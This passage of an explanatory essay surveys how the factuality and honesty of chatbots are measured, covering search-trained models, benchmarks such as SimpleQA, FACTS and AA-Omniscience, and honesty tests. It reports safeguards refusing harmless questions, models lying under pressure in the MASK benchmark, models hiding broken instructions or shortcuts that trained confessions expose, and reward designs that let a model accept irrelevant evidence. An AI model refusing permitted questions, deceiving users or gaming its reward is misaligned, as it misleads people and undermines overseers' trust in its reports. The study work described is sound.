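When sources disagree, a chatbot may report only one side. Venkit and colleagues tested this with 168 questions on contested subjects. Many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", lean towards one answer. The researchers called an answer one-sided if it didn't include points both for and against. 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Copilot's Think Deeper mode.

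Some of this one-sidedness is just what the user requested, because a person who asks for reasons against something may want only those. But in one example, researchers reversed the question and GPT-5 gave a one-sided answer in the opposite direction. The same web was available both times, so the question's wording determined which evidence the user saw.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research systems should link every important claim to specific evidence and disclose contradictions. AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence" label similarly makes contradictions explicit.

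Agreement between pages can also mislead. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a page is four times as likely to state it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent pages that state the claim raise its probability to about 98%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is only 80%, but the answer would still have three citations.

Sources copy one another often enough that a system has to check for it. In the EBU study, one Gemini answer about Musk relied on a Wikipedia page that attributed the claim to "some media outlets" but cited only one article, in *Le Monde*. A chatbot that cited both the Wikipedia page and the article would be counting one source twice.

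Machine-written pages add another risk. Yao and colleagues point to websites that publish AI-written news for advertising revenue. If such a site published their volcano story, a chatbot could cite it accurately. A verifier would pass the citation, and citation precision and recall would both be perfect. Someone would have to trace the story to its origin to discover that there was no eruption.

### Training a model to search

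Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to search and what to search for. In Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues published in 2025, the model reasons in text and writes a query when it needs information. Software runs the search and inserts the results, and the model can then search again or give a final answer. The training procedure ignores the inserted text when it adjusts the model, so the model doesn't learn to imitate its search results. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer.

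DeepResearcher, another 2025 method, moved this kind of training from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to the live web, but still scored the final answer. Neither reward asks whether the pages supported it. Fact-checking benchmarks such as FEVER and AVeriTeC are stricter, since a right verdict earns nothing without adequate evidence. The table applies both rules to four attempts at the same question:

| Attempt | Answer-only reward | Reward that requires evidence |
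|---|---|---|
| right answer, supporting page found | 1 | 1 |
| right answer, only irrelevant pages found | 1 | 0 |
| wrong answer, good page misread | 0 | 0 |
| wrong answer, only irrelevant pages found | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, the answer-only reward reinforces the second attempt as much as the first. The model may have produced the answer from memory or by guessing, but either way training teaches it to accept irrelevant pages. This reward can also make a model abstain less often when evidence is missing, as in *EchoSpec*.

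Rewarding a model only for correct answers backed by evidence gives it fewer successes to learn from. If an untrained model answers 30% of questions correctly and a verifier finds adequate evidence for 40% of those answers, only 12% of attempts are rewarded. The model also gets no reward for correct knowledge that the search failed to confirm. Giving half credit for correct answers without evidence would reduce both problems while still favouring answers with evidence.

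Requiring a model to cite evidence also doesn't make that evidence reliable. AVeriTeC provides reference evidence for comparison, but there is none for a new question that a model answers by searching the live web. If the reward accepts any supporting page, the model can keep searching until it finds one that agrees with its answer. The reward would have to account for the source's quality and any contrary pages the model retrieved.

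People can supply some of that judgement. For WebGPT, an early search model from 2021, OpenAI asked people to compare answers along with the passages the model had collected to support them. The reward then depends partly on evidence, but human comparison is far slower than matching a short answer against a key.

### Where searching reduces errors

The gain from searching depends on how much the model already knows. Let r be the chance that a search finds a page with the answer, a the model's accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it finds only other pages. Then

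accuracy with search = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a search finds helpful pages for 80% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those questions correctly but only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 84%. That is a large improvement for a model that would be right half the time from memory, but a loss for one that would be right 90% of the time. If the second model could ignore unhelpful pages and keep its 90% accuracy on those questions, searching would raise its overall accuracy to 94%.

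The measured results suggest that documents help mainly with claims a model cannot already judge from memory. They helped the small model Phi-4-mini with AVeriTeC claims but not with simple statements about cities, which it could already judge from memory. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, documents made GPT-4o more accurate on false claims, which it had mostly declined to judge from memory, and less accurate on true claims, most of which it had already judged correctly.

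Cited answers are also more reliable when one page can settle the question. Journalists in the EBU study found significant problems, not counting sourcing problems, in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. They found such problems in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which news organisations had revised repeatedly. A user asking about a number that keeps changing needs the date of each figure as well as a link.

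For many people, the alternative to asking a chatbot is searching the web themselves, which can also mislead them. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the two for people researching political issues during an election. Belief in true information rose and belief in false information fell, with similar changes in both groups. The study covered one country and a handful of models in short sessions. Because it compared chatbots with searching by hand, it can't show how much of the benefit came from retrieval.

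## How should the truthfulness of frontier models be measured?

A model that can't recall a fact may find it easily with a search engine, so a truthfulness score means little unless you know the test conditions. Most current benchmarks test memory, search or faithfulness to a supplied document, but measuring honesty requires a different kind of test.

### From TruthfulQA to SimpleQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was a standard test for several years. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, such as those about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Larger models of the time tended to do worse, apparently because they had learned more of the misconceptions.

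The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a dataset artefact much like FEVER's. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a few simple rules about the answer options could pick the right one 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. The original team then released a version with two options per question. The test was losing its value by then anyway, and *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated.

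In SimpleQA, the model has to write the answer itself, so it can't guess from a list of options. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it as a set of 4,326 short questions, each with one short answer. According to *HalluLens*, the answers also had to stay the same over time. Short answers are much easier to grade, but the SimpleQA paper leaves open whether a model that does well on them is also accurate in long answers.

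Haas and colleagues found many faults in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. At one stage of the clean-up, they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions because the wording was ambiguous or the sources disagreed about the answer. The automatic grader was too strict with numbers. It marked 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle as wrong because the answer key had 2,111,578. The cleaned set, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions and gives an acceptable range for such figures.

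SimpleQA Verified results also depend on how the scoring treats abstention. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. When they answered, they were right about equally often (55.9% and 54.1%). But the main score is the harmonic mean of that figure and the share of all questions answered correctly, so Gemini got 55.6 and Claude 28.3. Models that could use search tools scored close to 100%, so the benchmark is useful only as a test of memory.

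### Search and documents

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests from Google. The first consists of factual questions that the model must answer from memory. In the second, every model gets the same web search tool. In the third, called Grounding, the model writes a long answer from a supplied document, and it fails if any claim lacks support or the answer is too vague to help. For example, if a user wants the pros and cons of wind power, it isn't enough to write that wind is clean "but it has some challenges too". The fourth uses questions about images.

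These are some of the results from December 2025:

| Model | Memory | Search | Grounding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 41.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similarly low scores when answering from memory, but Claude scored much higher than Gemini when using a search engine. The leaderboard's overall score averages all four tests, so it doesn't show such differences.

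Cheng and colleagues kept only memory questions that five open-weight models had all answered wrongly, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 76.4% doesn't mean that it gets a quarter of everyday questions wrong. They also removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The search scores therefore don't measure everyday accuracy either, and the filter may partly explain why that model came last on the search test.

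Grounding is the only one of these tests designed for long answers, and it relies on a supplied document. To check long answers without one, developers still need claim-by-claim methods such as FActScore and VeriScore.

### Scores that penalise wrong answers

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a memory test that subtracts points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The score is

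100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

which sets the same 50% threshold for answering as TruthRL's reward. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not answered)

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly rather than declined, which is different from the share of its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets nine wrong and declines one has a hallucination rate of 90%. One that gets ten right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of 50%.

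The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. In results from before the November model releases, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy but scored 46. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Score | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
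| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Claude answered more questions correctly, but it also guessed much more often. Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, rank first and second on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). A model can rank high on accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate, as Fable 5.1's results show. OpenAI's smaller models have also guessed often. On 29 September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, down from 60% for the model it replaced.

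How testers handle refusals matters particularly for Claude. Its safeguards refuse some harmless questions, and testers can choose to pass these to a different Claude model, which is known as fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The Fable 5.1 results above come from tests that allowed fallback, so some answers may have come from another model.

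### Five checks on two benchmarks

The older field's mistakes suggest five checks for any factuality benchmark. The table applies them to AA-Omniscience and FACTS.

| Check | AA-Omniscience | FACTS |
|---|---|---|
| Do models fail without the evidence, or with a trivial strategy? | now passes | partly, for search only |
| Have people audited the answer key? | no published error rate | passes for memory and search |
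| Do the questions and answers have dates where they need them? | passes | passes |
| Are the test questions hidden and renewed? | hidden, partly renewed | hidden in part, Grounding not renewed |
| Does the automatic judge agree with people? | compared, but no error rate | measured, and weak on Grounding |

AA-Omniscience supplies no documents and asks for exact names, dates or numbers, so a claim-only baseline has little to exploit. But a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Leading models now score around 50, so a score of 0 would no longer rank near the top.

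For FACTS, the natural baseline is a model's score without the document, image or search tool. In early tests on one group of search questions, Gemini models scored 30% without search and 38% with it, which suggests that search added little. Cheng and colleagues later removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, but a newer model may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without it. They report no such baseline for Grounding, so a model could earn credit there by writing from memory whenever its memory matches the document.

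**Labels.** Three people checked each answer in the FACTS memory and search tests. AA-Omniscience relies on an automated agent to write, filter and revise its questions. The AA-Omniscience paper mentions manual review, but its account of the method gives no error rate.

Auditing the answer key matters more after a benchmark's builders have removed the easy questions. Suppose 30 answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong, and a strong model gets 10% of the other 970 questions wrong. The model will also be marked wrong on the 30 questions with bad answers, since it gives the true answer. If the builders keep only the 127 questions it was marked wrong on, 24% of the new test will have wrong answers in the key. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions to make version 1.1, which could have raised the share of bad labels in the same way. In FACTS, people checked the memory questions after the filtering,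 which is the better order.

The FACTS memory questions concern fixed facts or name a date, and raters judged that the answers to its search questions were unlikely to change within five years. AA-Omniscience includes details such as software version numbers in its questions and estimates when each answer first became public. These measures help keep the answer key correct but exclude the kind of fact that chatbots handle worst, such as a rising death toll. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that FACTS doesn't cover fast-changing information. Its search test also uses the live web, so scores should be reported with the date of the run. A page that quotes the public questions with their answers could appear next month, and a model that found it would be using leaked evidence.

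**Hidden questions.** Once a benchmark's answers are online, developers may train on them without noticing, which is known as contamination. All of SimpleQA Verified is public, so a high score from a 2026 model could partly reflect memorised answers. FACTS keeps about half of its memory questions private, but its headline figure averages the public and private halves. If contamination raised a model's score on the public half by 20 points, its published memory score would rise by 10. The second version of Grounding also kept the first version's prompts and changed only the judges.

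AA-Omniscience provides better evidence against contamination. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, so there was no sign of a general advantage from having seen the public set. The comparison can't rule out leaks of the private questions, which testers have to send to the developers' servers whenever they run a commercial model. That is one reason to replace questions regularly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave hidden test sets more weight in its overall index to prevent gaming.

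**Judges.** Jackson and colleagues chose their grading model because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did, but this doesn't tell us how often it is wrong. Google's figures for Grounding do, and they are worrying. People had rated 320 answers, about 252 of them as grounded in the document. The published precision and recall imply these results for the two judges:

| Judge | Accepted, of 252 grounded answers | Accepted, of 68 ungrounded answers | Accuracy |
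|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 71.6% |

Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by macro F1 because a program that called every answer grounded would have been 78.8% accurate without catching any errors. Even so, their two judges on average accepted 78% of the grounded answers and 42% of the ungrounded ones. If those rates held for every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score 78%, and a real difference of ten points between two models would appear as less than four.

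The judges' error rates probably vary between the tested models. If the rates were constant, a model that was never grounded would score 42%, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 29.3%. Some of its answers may have failed for being too vague, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% might therefore be close to the highest score the judges would give any model, or well below it. The FACTS developers see considerable headroom in the suite, but on Grounding, some of it could be judge error, which better models would not remove.

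### How big does a lead have to be?

In an older AA-Omniscience table from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. The benchmark has 6,000 questions, so one point equals 60 questions. Marking a right answer wrong lowers a model's score by the equivalent of two questions, because the model loses the credit and also takes the penalty. Thirty such mistakes against Claude, or 0.5% of the questions, would account for the whole lead.

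Mistakes that hurt both models equally cancel out, so what matters is the difference between their error rates. Suppose someone hand-checks 500 answers from each model and finds that the key or the judge wrongly failed 3% of them. The 95% margin of error for each rate is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

and the margin for the gap between the two scores is

2 × √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 4.2 points

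where the 2 reflects the double cost. So even after 1,000 hand checks, nobody could say whether GPT-6 Astra's one-point lead was real. The same goes for Claude Opus 5.5's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 in the newer table (48 to 46). Gemini 4 Carbon's six-point lead over Opus 5.5 would survive.

The assumed 3% may be too low. Seo and colleagues found that at least 6.7% of the labels in a collection of verification benchmarks were wrong, and correcting them changed the ranking. At that rate, the margin would be 6.2 points, and Carbon's lead would also fall inside it. This is a pessimistic case, because verification labels are probably harder to get right than answers to short questions.

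Repeating the test doesn't remove this kind of error, because the answer key has the same mistakes in every run. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that the scores had a standard deviation below 0.005. They must mean 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, or half a point on the published scale, because changing a single answer moves the published score by more than 0.005. Even with variation this small, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of up to 0.7 points.

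### Getting it right every time

A model's total score can also stay stable when many of its answers vary from run to run. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model answers each of 600 of the 6,000 questions correctly. Its AA-Omniscience score would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, because the lucky and unlucky tosses mostly cancel out. Someone who asked one of those 600 questions would still have only a 50% chance of getting a correct answer.

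*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency directly. Its benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model attempted every prompt six times without tools. The researchers used the results to calculate the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of the four prompts in a family four times.

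| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

At the highest reasoning effort tested, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 94.9% on single attempts and 74.3% when all 16 had to be right.

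Some fall is inevitable, since each extra attempt is another chance to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 attempts right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts. It must have failed these nearly every time, since its chance of getting the same prompt right four times in a row was 97.5%, almost the same as the 97.8% for one attempt. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts a model always failed and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

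An accuracy figure based on one attempt per question can't show whether a model's errors are consistent or random. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on factual questions. One always gets the same tenth of them wrong, and the other has a 10% chance of error each time it answers a question. If a user asks each question four times, the first model is right every time on 90% of questions and the second on only 66% (0.9⁴). The second model's errors are easier to catch because asking again will often produce a different answer. The first model repeats its errors, so only outside evidence will reveal them. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of error a model makes before deciding whether sampling several answers is worth the extra compute.

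The exact figures from *Humanity's First Exam* don't carry over to factual accuracy, because it doesn't test factual knowledge. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes the models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of easy tasks. Individual human raters working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original prompts right, and nobody tested whether they would do so repeatedly or on the variants.

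The benchmark does well on the checks. Its builders keep 432 of the 544 prompts private. They audited the prompts by hand and discarded 115 of 251 families for problems such as ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a variant that changed the task. They also had a different company's model review the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as ones that might deserve credit. This suggests that few good answers were marked wrong, but the review can't reveal bad answers marked right, and it was done by a model rather than a person.

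### Accuracy and honesty

A model can also be consistently wrong because it is misstating what it believes, and a factuality score can't detect this.

Suppose a company has recalled a heater, and a model is answering customers' questions on its behalf. There are four possibilities:

| What the model believes | What it tells the customer | Factuality score | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| there was a recall | there was a recall | right | yes |
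| there was a recall | there was no recall | wrong | no |
| there was no recall | there was no recall | wrong | yes |
| there was no recall | there was a recall | right | no |

The lie in the second row and the honest mistake in the third get the same score. The last model gets full marks even though it was trying to deceive the customer and told the truth by accident. Adding more questions or a perfect judge wouldn't help, because the answer doesn't contain the information needed to tell these cases apart.

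In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare what a model says with what it believes. They first give the model a reason to say something false, such as instructions to protect a client's reputation, and record what it says. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting and treat that answer as the model's belief. If the two answers conflict, they count the first as a lie. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the truth. Many leading models of early 2025 lied readily under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady progress and missed the lack of improvement in honesty.

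The neutral answer is only a proxy for what the model believes. A model that told the same lie in both settings would pass as honest but mistaken. It is also debatable whether a model that follows instructions to act as a company's spokesman is lying or playing a part, although a customer who believed it would be misled either way.

Researchers have since looked for other evidence of what a model believes. *Liars' Bench* (2025) collects lies and honest answers from open-weight models to test lie detectors, including ones that examine a model's internal activity. Existing detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone wasn't enough to determine whether the model had lied. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had broken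 any instructions or taken shortcuts. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model wasn't penalized for admitting a fault. The model often admitted to faults that its main answer had concealed, and training improved this modestly. But the grader still has to judge whether a confession is honest, and it can make mistakes just as a factuality judge can.

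Honesty tests also need repeated attempts at each question. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time and the opposite answer 10% of the time, whether or not it is under pressure. If a tester compares one answer given under pressure with one given in a neutral setting, the two will conflict 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the pressure had no effect. The tester can measure this baseline by comparing pairs of neutral answers, and only conflicts beyond that rate would be evidence of lying.
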